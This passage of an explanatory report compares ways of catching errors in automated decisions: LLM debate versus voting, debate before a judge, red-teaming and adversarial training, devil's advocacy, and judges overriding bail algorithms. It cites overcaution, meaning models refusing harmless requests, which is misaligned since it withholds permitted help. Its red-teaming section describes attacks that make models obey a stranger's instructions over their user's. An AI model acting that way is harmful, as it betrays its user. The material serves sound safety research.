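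In the best mixture, five copies of a model answer separately. Five copies then read all five answers and write new ones, and a third layer of five does the same with the new answers. A final copy reads the last five answers and writes the decision. Although the method is called a mixture, all the copies in this test were of a single model. Unlike in debate, no copy carries the earlier exchanges forward, and the last step combines the answers instead of counting votes.

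Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead could easily be due to chance. Each score is also the best of several configurations tested on the same questions, and debate and the mixture had two settings to vary, while voting had only one. The mixture's 2.7-point lead is more credible because the mixture also did well at other budgets and on a second benchmark.

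| Study and test | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, four tasks | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-7B, hard multiple choice | 57.3% | 66.7% (after isolated revision) | 60.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, facts from several passages | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B, facts from several passages | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
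| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B, school mathematics | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, academic questions | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

### What the exchange changes

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. In 6,525 debates among open models, a right majority became wrong 251 times (a "collapse"), and a wrong majority became right 804 times (a "correction"). Keeping the first majority answer every time would therefore have lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

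This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the baseline is a vote on three answers, whereas each debate produced twelve. The scoring also broke ties alphabetically. When three copies gave three different answers, the "majority" was the one whose letter came first, and a debate that then settled on the right option counted as a correction.

A follow-up experiment treated ties as undecided. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, debate raised the number of right decisions from 1,384 to 1,465 out of 2,000, a gain of 81. Corrections outnumbered collapses 78 to 43, which accounts for 35 of the gain. The other 46 came, on balance, from panels that had started without a majority.

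The follow-up also included copies that revised privately, starting from the same first answers. In 12 repeated settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When Li and colleagues gave ties the credit that a random tie-break would earn, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of debate to 0.4 points against it. So debate mostly helped panels agree, and a few more votes might have done the same. Ties may also explain why private revision was less accurate than debate here but more accurate in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, where teams of ten would have tied less often and had a rule for settling ties.

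Hu and colleagues' results with Llama on multi-passage questions show the same pattern. In the 74 cases where all three votes differed, debate fixed 16 of the vote's errors and spoiled two right answers. In the other 226, where at least two votes agreed, it fixed 31 and spoiled 35. Debating only those 74 cases would have given 45.0% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for debating everything, though the difference is not statistically significant. It would also have missed 31 of the 47 errors that debate fixed.

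When most models start a debate with the same wrong answer, it is hard to correct through debate alone. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on earlier work by Estornell and Liu, explains that these models probably share a mistaken belief, and each one that repeats it makes it more persuasive to the rest. The paper's remedy is to give debaters a memory of past debates, with a record of who turned out to be right. Like counter-evidence, this memory adds information from outside the debate.

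Models can also debate without changing their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had two or three recent models discuss 50 political and social questions. When the models were told to be friendly, 71% to 96% of their replies reported strong agreement with the other side, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to be hostile. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first. Because the questions have no right answers, the study can't show whether changing answers more often would have been an improvement.

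Bertalanič and Fortuna's small models had the opposite fault, adopting the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time. The final vote repeats the first one whether all the models keep their answers or all adopt the majority's.

### Why the results disagree

The number of rounds explains some of the disagreement. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. In Choi and colleagues' test with Qwen, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Wunderlich and colleagues' best debate used four copies and two rounds, and they found that adding copies helped more reliably than adding rounds. The later rounds of a long debate also use computation that could have produced more votes.

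Whether debate or voting works better also depends on the task. On arithmetic, a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another while its correct answers match, which is ideal for voting. Debate can help more on questions where the most common answer is wrong. On questions that Llama 3.1 70B solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, Wunderlich and colleagues found that using 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%. But that figure is an average across all their methods, so it doesn't show that debate was responsible. The effect of token limits also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues gave each debater only 192 tokens for its first answer, which may be too few to work through a mathematics problem and could explain Llama's low score in mathematics.

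Different models are useful mainly as voters. People often want them for debate because copies of one model share mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models, which overturned 63.7% of initial majority answers that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But a vote on nine answers from the same three models was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for debate, a small but statistically significant difference. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by more than ten points, and there too the vote gained more than the debate.

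Adding weaker models can make results worse. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, a mixture of three copies of a large model scored 70.1%, while a deeper mixture that added two copies of a much smaller model scored 67.5%. Giving copies of one model different personas is no substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues' debaters lost accuracy when told to adopt personas, and lost the most when the personas were nearly identical.

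Model strength doesn't fully explain why the results differ. The result favoring debate comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, and most of the contrary results come from smaller models. But when Choi and colleagues tested three copies of GPT-4 on four tasks, voting and debate scored within about 1.5 points of each other. None of the four tests that gave voting and debate equal computation used a leading commercial model.

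### Debate before a judge who cannot check alone

In peer debate, the debaters have the same information and make the decision themselves. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed that two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who decides which to believe but could not work out or verify the answer alone. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

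In another version of the physiotherapy case, the patient's hospital file has 400 pages and the clerk has no time to read it. One model argues that the session fell within 90 days of surgery, and the other argues that it did not. Each must cite a page, and the clerk reads only the cited pages. Taking nine votes from the clerk instead would not help, because a clerk who has not seen the file could only guess. Choi and colleagues' second premise also fails, because the arguments give the clerk information that a count of answers does not.

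Two 2024 studies tested language models as debaters: *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan and colleagues and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by Kenton and colleagues. According to Ferreira and colleagues, debate has succeeded most clearly in this research when the debaters know something the judge does not. Qian reports that in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters could read an article the judge could not see. Results on other tasks were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit.

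Work from 2026 suggests that a judge does better when it considers one specific accusation at a time, as in Nie and colleagues' OSVerify. Their validator could read the whole proof, which gave it an advantage over a judge who sees only what the debaters quote. A judge can also misjudge a case despite good evidence. One ruled for a faulty program after working out the program's output incorrectly.

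Unlike peer debate, debate before a judge can test whether someone who knows less than the debaters can work out which one to believe. But making the judge more accurate may not reduce wrong decisions, because a judge with the final say on every claim must still be right more often than the software. Using a judge makes sense when nobody can establish how accurate the software is, or when the software might argue for an answer that its own information suggests is wrong. A fair test would also include a judge who sees the quoted pages without the arguments, since the pages alone might explain the improvement.

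## Red-teaming

A debate ends with a verdict on one question. A red team looks for kinds of question that a system keeps getting wrong, so that its developer can repair the system before it makes more of the same errors. The work runs in a loop:

1. Testers choose inputs that they expect the system to handle badly.
2. They record the failures and group those that seem to share a cause.
3. The developer changes the system, for instance by training it on better answers to the failed inputs, adding a filter or rewriting a rule.
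4. The testers try again with the old inputs and with new ones.

OpenAI describes this loop in the safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 models. Its staff reproduce each reported failure, apply a fix and test again. Automated red-teaming continues after the models' public release.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's software decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 3,000 wrong. The surgery clause matters in 1,000 of the 100,000 claims, and the software wrongly denies 600 of those. A red team writes 500 claims designed to cause errors, and the software gets 200 wrong, 120 of them because of the surgery clause. The developer's repair then removes 90% of the errors that involve this clause.

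| | Errors before the repair | Errors after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The red team's 500 claims | 200 (40%) | 92 (18.4%) |
| A year's 100,000 real claims | 3,000 (3%) | 2,460 (2.46%) |

The failure rate on the red team's claims more than halves, while errors in ordinary use fall by 18%. Calculating the second figure from the first requires knowing how often each kind of claim arrives. The repair prevents 540 wrong denials a year, and appeals could correct as many only if 540 patients appealed and won. The repair does not reverse last year's 600 wrong denials.

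A repair might also introduce new errors, such as applying the clause to patients who never had surgery. In this example, the repair would add more errors than it removed if it made more than 540 of the 97,000 correct decisions wrong, or about 0.56%. Testers would miss these new errors if they reran only the failed claims, so they also need to rerun a sample of ordinary ones.

### What a failure rate measures

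The failure rate a red team finds depends heavily on who chooses the inputs. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find inputs that make other models follow a stranger's instructions instead of their user's. In a set of scenarios testing GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and human testers succeeded in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

In *ASTRA* (2025), the measured failure rate of a coding assistant that had seemed robust similarly jumped from 22% to over 90% after the red team improved its method. The assistants were anonymous, and the red team matched them between rounds by the wording of their refusals, so the comparison is a little uncertain.

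The reported failure rate also depends on how testers count failures. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answer each provocative question three times. On average, 42.8% of the answers were unsafe. At least one of a model's three answers was unsafe for 53.1% of the questions, and all three were unsafe for 32.4%.

A failure rate can rise while the failures become less serious. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacking model and a defence take turns training against each other. Over three cycles, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the average harm score of what it obtained fell from 0.47 to 0.22. A red team that reported only the success rate would conclude that the defence had got worse.

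### Training on questions that fooled a model

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers were already studying whether the failures people find in a model make good training data. In adversarial data collection, people write questions that a model gets wrong but a person can answer, and developers then train a model on them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed workers short passages from Wikipedia and asked for five questions on each. Some workers earned a bonus for every question that fooled a model, while others wrote ordinary questions with no model involved.

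The table gives results for the language model RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. An earlier model, BERT, had answered all the hard test questions incorrectly.

| Training questions | Hard questions answered exactly right | Ordinary questions answered exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 74.4% |
| Attempts to fool BERT, successful or not | 48.0% | 72.5% |
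| Only the attempts that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |

Training on the successful attempts raised scores by 6.3 points on hard questions and lowered them by 6.5 on ordinary ones. If a system's users ask both kinds, this training improves the overall score only when more than about 51% of their questions are hard. Training on all the attempts improves it once 27% are hard, because it keeps most of the gain and loses much less on ordinary questions. A red team that discards the inputs its system handled correctly may therefore be losing useful training material.

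The gain carried over to hard questions that other researchers had collected, where RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher after training on the successful attempts than after training on ordinary questions. But when Kaushik and colleagues tested models on 12 outside question sets that weren't designed to fool a model, those trained on the successful attempts usually did worse than those trained on ordinary questions.

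Workers in the earlier study faced a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the model is retrained repeatedly. Over 20 rounds, workers wrote sentences about ten passages. In one condition, a model judged whether each sentence followed from its passage, and the researchers retrained it after every round, so workers had to find new ways to fool it. In another, the model stayed fixed, and in a third, there was no model.

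For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences were the best training material. By the end, the model trained on sentences from the changing condition made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Experts wrote the nearly 1,000 test examples without trying to fool any model, so the test was closer to ordinary use. Sentences from the changing condition also helped a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% accuracy with them and 83.1% with ordinary ones. Each cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary sentence, but by the end more ordinary sentences were adding little.

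Twenty rounds of finding and repairing failures improved the model only on the ten passages, which the testers had covered thoroughly. On two outside test sets, all the trained models scored about the same as the model they had started from. For the insurer, this suggests that testers should work from the kinds of claim it receives.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly concerns harmful or manipulated answers, where an error means that a model complied with input it should have refused or ignored. Developers usually measure the effect of a repair by red-teaming the model again. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) retested three models after training them on the failures it had found. Depending on the test, failure rates fell by 17 to 83 percentage points for Qwen and 24 to 66 for Granite, but by only 0 to 3 for Llama.

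Llama had improved more than its failure rate shows. The red team needed two to four times as many queries to make it fail, and the number of successful inputs per goal fell by 59% to 92% across the three models. Because testers keep trying until something works, a system can become much harder to break and still fail nearly every test. The number of inputs that cause a failure may matter more in ordinary use, where most people ask once.

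A new repair might also undo an old one. *RvB* (2026) tested for this by running later versions of a filter on inputs from earlier rounds. The filter's performance on those inputs improved, and it seldom blocked harmless ones. However, it stopped only 45% of the current red team's attempts, up from none. Its score on one outside benchmark rose from 96% to 99%, but the starting score was too high for the gain to show much about whether the repairs generalise.

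Tests on inputs unlike those used for the repair have had mixed results. In *CHASE*, the harm score on five kinds of attack kept out of training fell from about 0.48 (inferred from the reported percentage reductions) to 0.272 after one cycle, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. Each later cycle lowered the score by about half as much as the one before. *AutoRed* (2025), which trained a small Llama model on 2,000 red-team prompts, found a marked improvement on a test whose prompts were similar in style to the training prompts, and attributed the gain to that similarity.

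The largest effort so far is OpenAI's. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that models overfit to small collections of known failures, so they trained an automated tester to keep producing new ones. OpenAI used the tester's output to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that one class of input that made GPT-5.1 fail more than 95% of the time now causes failures less than 10% of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the tester's simplest type of attempt, in which it writes to the model directly.

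The paper also reports tests of GPT-5.6 on scenarios and strong attacks that it had not met in training, including all of agentic coding. It behaved correctly between just over 50% and 89% of the time. These tests were deliberately hard, and scoring mistakes made a perfect result impossible on some of them. But the contrast with 0.05% shows how much a failure rate can depend on whether the developer has already trained the model on similar inputs.

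GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 on scenarios from a public contest, far less often than against earlier models. This is good evidence that the repairs carried over to new scenarios. It is weaker evidence that they would hold up against new testers, because GPT-Red supplied both the training inputs and the test, and *ASTRA* found that a better method could expose faults in a system that had looked sound. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in other ways, so the red-team training may not explain all of the improvement.

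A model can also lower its failure rate by refusing more requests, just as an insurer could avoid wrongly approving claims by denying all of them. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected, but its announcement includes no figures.

### Storing the lessons of a debate

RedDebate combines red-teaming with multi-agent debate. Three models debate a provocative question for three rounds. In the most successful version, a fourth model questions their reasoning between rounds. A separate evaluator then labels every answer safe or unsafe. If any answer was unsafe, another model writes down what went wrong, and the debaters can use this lesson on later questions.

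Asad and colleagues compared this with self-critique, in which each model revised its own answers under human-written rules. The table gives the share of unsafe answers across all rounds. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful material, and CoSafe contains conversations where the danger is less obvious. Trio A consists of small Mistral, Llama and Phi models, and trio B consists of somewhat larger Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

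| Method | HarmBench, trio A | HarmBench, trio B | CoSafe, trio A | CoSafe, trio B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision without rules | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| The same debate, with stored lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
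| The same debate, with lessons turned into blocking rules | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Without stored lessons, debate did worse than rule-guided self-critique on HarmBench and better on CoSafe. With lessons stored as text, debate did better in all four columns, though its lead for trio A on HarmBench was only 0.2 points. Much of the improvement seems to come from the lessons. In a related test with trio A, they cut the share of unsafe answers from 36.8% to 16.5% before the models had exchanged any arguments. The share fell to 11.7% with three rounds of debate but was 18.4% with five. A fairer test of debate would give the same lessons to the models doing self-critique.

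These figures compare methods at equal numbers of revisions. A debater generated about 2,100 tokens per turn, against about 1,350 for self-critique, so Asad and colleagues also let self-critique continue until the totals roughly matched. They conclude that debate still did better, but show the error rates only in a chart. Qwen needed up to nine self-critique revisions to approach what it achieved in three rounds of debate. The DeepSeek model corrected nothing more after its third revision, and Llama and Phi sometimes got worse as they revised. The matched totals count only the text that the models generated, and leave out the computation used to read one another's answers.

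Debate also made some safe answers unsafe. A model that had briefly refused a request in the first round might engage with it after reading the other answers, and give a harmful answer. This would be a drawback in an ordinary review, but it is useful in red-teaming, which aims to find such failures. When Asad and colleagues stopped each debate as soon as all three answers were safe, they used 46% fewer model calls but collected fewer lessons, and the share of unsafe answers in later use rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

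The lessons carried over to new questions better than most of the repairs above. Asad and colleagues gave Qwen the lessons from HarmBench and tested it, without debate, on two benchmarks they hadn't used to produce those lessons. Unsafe answers fell from 41.5% to 6.5% on one and from 6.2% to 1.2% on the other. Lessons from CoSafe worked almost as well.

The very low rates for blocking rules should be read with more caution. GPT-4o generated trio A's HarmBench rules from the lessons of 120 debates on that benchmark, so the rules may work partly by matching its questions. The scoring also left out cases where the software applying the rules crashed or returned malformed replies. These cases made up 13% to 22% of responses for trio B on HarmBench, depending on the model. The automatic evaluator agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of answers, so differences of a point or two between methods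 mean little.

Asad and colleagues tested whether the lessons made models refuse harmless requests, using questions that only look dangerous. Lessons stored as text changed the share of these questions that trio A's models answered by less than a percentage point. When the researchers also trained the models on the lessons, Mistral's share fell from 73.6% to 59.6% and Phi's from 80.8% to 72.8%, while Llama's rose slightly. If nearly all of a system's users ask harmless questions, a drop of 8 to 14 points could easily outweigh the harmful answers that the lessons prevent, unless each harmful answer does far more harm than a needless refusal.

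## People as challengers

Organisations appointed people to object long before anyone gave a language model that job. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces the practice to the Catholic Church. From 1587, a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming their miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983.

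Management researchers turned the idea into two procedures for groups. In *devil's advocacy*, one member or subgroup attacks a plan but does not have to propose another. In *dialectical inquiry*, the critic also argues for an alternative plan. If the insurer's managers were deciding whether to keep the ten-session limit, a devil's advocate would look for everything wrong with it. In a dialectical inquiry, someone would also argue for a different rule.

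### What counted as a better decision

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both procedures with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. The groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their assumptions and plans. The groups with built-in opposition got better ratings, but Chanin and Simko (1991) report in *The Boundaries Extended* that members of these groups were less satisfied. Using new data, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups using either procedure produced better recommendations than their own members did on average, while consensus groups did not. This is a fairly easy standard to meet, since a group could do so by adopting its best member's answer.

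Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). This research usually compared the devil's advocate with an expert's plan that nobody criticised.

A plan can impress a panel of judges and still fail, so high ratings don't necessarily mean fewer errors. Some experiments did use tasks with right answers. Much of the research comparing the two procedures used an abstract task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues. But Schweiger and Finger (1984) found the results of that research equivocal, and their own findings suggested that the order in which people read the material could affect the results.

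The experiments also disagree on which procedure is better. In the 1986 study, judges gave higher ratings to the assumptions of the dialectical inquiry groups. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found the reverse with 25 groups. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) also found devil's advocacy more effective, as it led groups to consider more options and choose a better-rated one. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and concluded that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, while the field studies used practising managers.

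Chanin and Simko had groups run a simulated company, partly to avoid relying on judges' opinions. Dialectical inquiry led groups to spend more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko count as better long-term planning. But they tested each procedure on only four groups of students and two of managers, and higher spending, like a judge's rating, doesn't measure accuracy.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

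Nemeth objects to both procedures on the grounds that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part. In her first experiment, begun in 1998, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages they read were scripted, and in some groups one "member" argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed that this was the member's real opinion, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

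Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original view, even though the technique is meant to make people question it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate is more useful when the group knows what she really thinks. An accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every group during a discussion of a management problem. In one condition, the others knew that the advocate believed the position she had been asked to argue. Even this advocate did not significantly increase the number or quality of the solutions that participants proposed afterwards, whereas a sincere dissenter did. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage or conviction, and that people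 see no point in trying to persuade someone who is acting.

These experiments measured thinking and creativity rather than error, because neither task had a right answer. They also show how much an objection's effect depends on the listeners, since the words stayed the same. Sincerity should matter less when an objection comes with evidence that can be checked, such as a discharge letter, which proves the same date whoever presents it. A model instructed to object is always an appointed devil's advocate, but Nemeth tested only human listeners, and a model listening to the objection may not respond to role-playing as they did.

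### When each member holds different facts

In most experiments on devil's advocacy, every member of a group had the same information. In a *hidden profile* task, each member has some facts that the others lack, and the facts they share point to the wrong choice. The group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. Researchers know the right answer, so they can check the group's choice against it.

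*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used such a task to test sincere dissent. Groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. The researchers assigned people to groups based on which candidate each had preferred beforehand.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
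| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the right one | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and at least one preferred the right one | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong, although the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.044). Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group exchanged no facts. Having a member who was right helped much more than disagreement alone, and giving everyone the full file worked best.

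In nearly all of these groups, the majority was wrong at the start, so dissent could correct many errors and had almost no correct majorities to overturn. The results can't be applied directly to software that is right 95% of the time.

Assigned roles had less effect in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006). In half of the 28 groups, each member argued for one of three options and members swapped options every three minutes, so every option, including the right one, always had an advocate. These groups mentioned 60% of the facts, compared with 53% in free discussion, but their decisions were not significantly better. Only 7% of the hidden-profile discussions in the two kinds of group combined ended with the right choice. When most or all members had preferred one option beforehand, the group chose it 91% of the time.

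Greitemeyer and colleagues also added a task in which the shared facts pointed to the right answer, to check whether the assigned roles made decisions worse. Groups solved it 89% of the time, and the roles made no significant difference. But with so few groups, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized overall effect on decisions, good or bad.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports a more favourable result. The researchers divided the clues to a murder mystery among the members of each group. Some groups had a devil's advocate, who was told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently, according to Roberto (2012) in *Devil's Advocates*. These groups made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit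 may shrink when the true answer is harder to uncover, which could explain the difference from Greitemeyer and colleagues' result. The advocate's job also differed between the studies, and questioning everyone's reasoning may bring out more clues than arguing for an assigned option.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. The two kinds of dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups had to decide repeatedly whether to keep funding a losing course of action. They were less inclined to persist when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. However,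 according to De Dreu and Weingart, the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

### Accepting too much and overriding too much

When software makes the first decision, a human reviewer can fail in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A reviewer with this bias confirms wrong decisions, so the repair rate is low. *Needless override* means replacing a right decision with a wrong one, which raises the damage rate.

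Like a model's flip rate, the share of recommendations that people follow doesn't measure how often they accept wrong ones or reject right ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the recommendations they rejected were wrong.

Good evidence shows that recommendations can change judges' decisions without giving them new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation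 reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame. This motive is different from trust in machines, and training clerks to be more sceptical of software would not remove it.

Public pressure can also increase agreement with algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Released defendants missed court or were rearrested at almost the same rate, so following the algorithm more closely brought little visible benefit.

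In laboratory studies, whether a person and an algorithm work well together depends on the baseline. In *Man and machine* (2019), Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most informative field evidence. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but the judge made the final decision. By law, the judge could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

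The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of those recommendations, and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

Scoring these overrides is difficult because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court or commit a new offence. Nobody can observe whether the detention was necessary. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so that the judges saw similar defendants. Their method has three steps:

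1. For defendants at or below a given risk score, they compare judges who released different shares of them, and extrapolate to what would have happened if a judge had released them all.
2. They repeat this for many cut-off scores. This gives the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at any release rate.
3. They compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

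effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Holding the release rate fixed keeps a judge from looking inaccurate just for preferring to release more people. A positive result means the judge was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random. These are percentages of judges, so they don't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes.

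The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many overrides were harmful. In 1,000 cases, judges overrode about 187 recommendations and released about 830 defendants. An extra 2.4% of those released, or about 20 people, missed court or were rearrested. Because the number of releases is fixed, each of them took the place of someone who would have attended court and not been rearrested, so about 20 more people were detained needlessly. Overriding therefore added about 40 errors. Roughly 113 overrides must have made a right decision wrong, while 74 made a wrong one right, a ratio of about three harmful overrides to every two helpful ones.

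This estimate assumes that each judge released the same share of defendants as the algorithm recommended, which is nearly true of the judges as a group but not of each judge. It also counts a needless detention and a risky release as equally bad. Angelova and colleagues' own result is more robust, and it changed little when they counted only missed court dates or only violent offences.

Sentencing judges also depart from algorithmic risk scores in patterns that have little to do with evidence about the case. *Man and machine* reports that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures in Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study. But judges may lawfully pursue several aims in sentencing, so a departure is not necessarily an error. *Man and machine* also cites a review that rated its own evidence as weak because more than half of the studies were at serious risk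 of bias.

### Information that the software lacked

People often defend human review by arguing that a person sees things a program cannot. The bail study tests this argument. Judges had a report with facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and sometimes a court officer's notes about mental illness or threats to a victim. They generally decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing usually lasted under five minutes.

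The officers had recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, so more than half of their overrides were made without such a recommendation.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used. To find out how else the judges differed, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so their use of additional facts must have improved those decisions. The worse judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made fewer mistakes if they had applied their own habits consistently and considered only the facts the algorithm used.

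In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

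Research in other professions, which Angelova and colleagues summarise, is mixed:

- Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees.
- Most departures from a treatment guideline for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random.
- Doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.
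- Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions were not more often right on average, unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

The guidelines in the second and third examples came from medical evidence rather than software, but the reviewer faces the same problem. A doctor who overrides a guideline needs to know something about the patient that makes the general rule wrong.

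In the physiotherapy case, the clerk who asks the hospital for a discharge letter is well placed to correct an error, because the software never had the date of the operation and the policy specifies exactly why that date matters. A clerk who only rereads the software's file can improve on the decision only by reading the file better than the software did. The bail judges were in between. They had additional facts, but no rule set how much an address or a history of illness should count, and most of them guessed badly.

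An insurer could therefore let clerks override a denial only when they cite a fact that the software lacked and a clause that makes it relevant. Ali tested a similar evidence rule on models. The insurer could also give more freedom to clerks with a good record, but finding them would take a long time. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge, and their estimates were still too imprecise to reliably identify the better 10% of judges.

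## Appeals by the people affected

A clerk who reviews an insurer's denials has to decide which ones to look at. In an appeal system, the patients make that choice, and they often know something the insurer doesn't. For example, the physiotherapy patient knows whether there was an operation.

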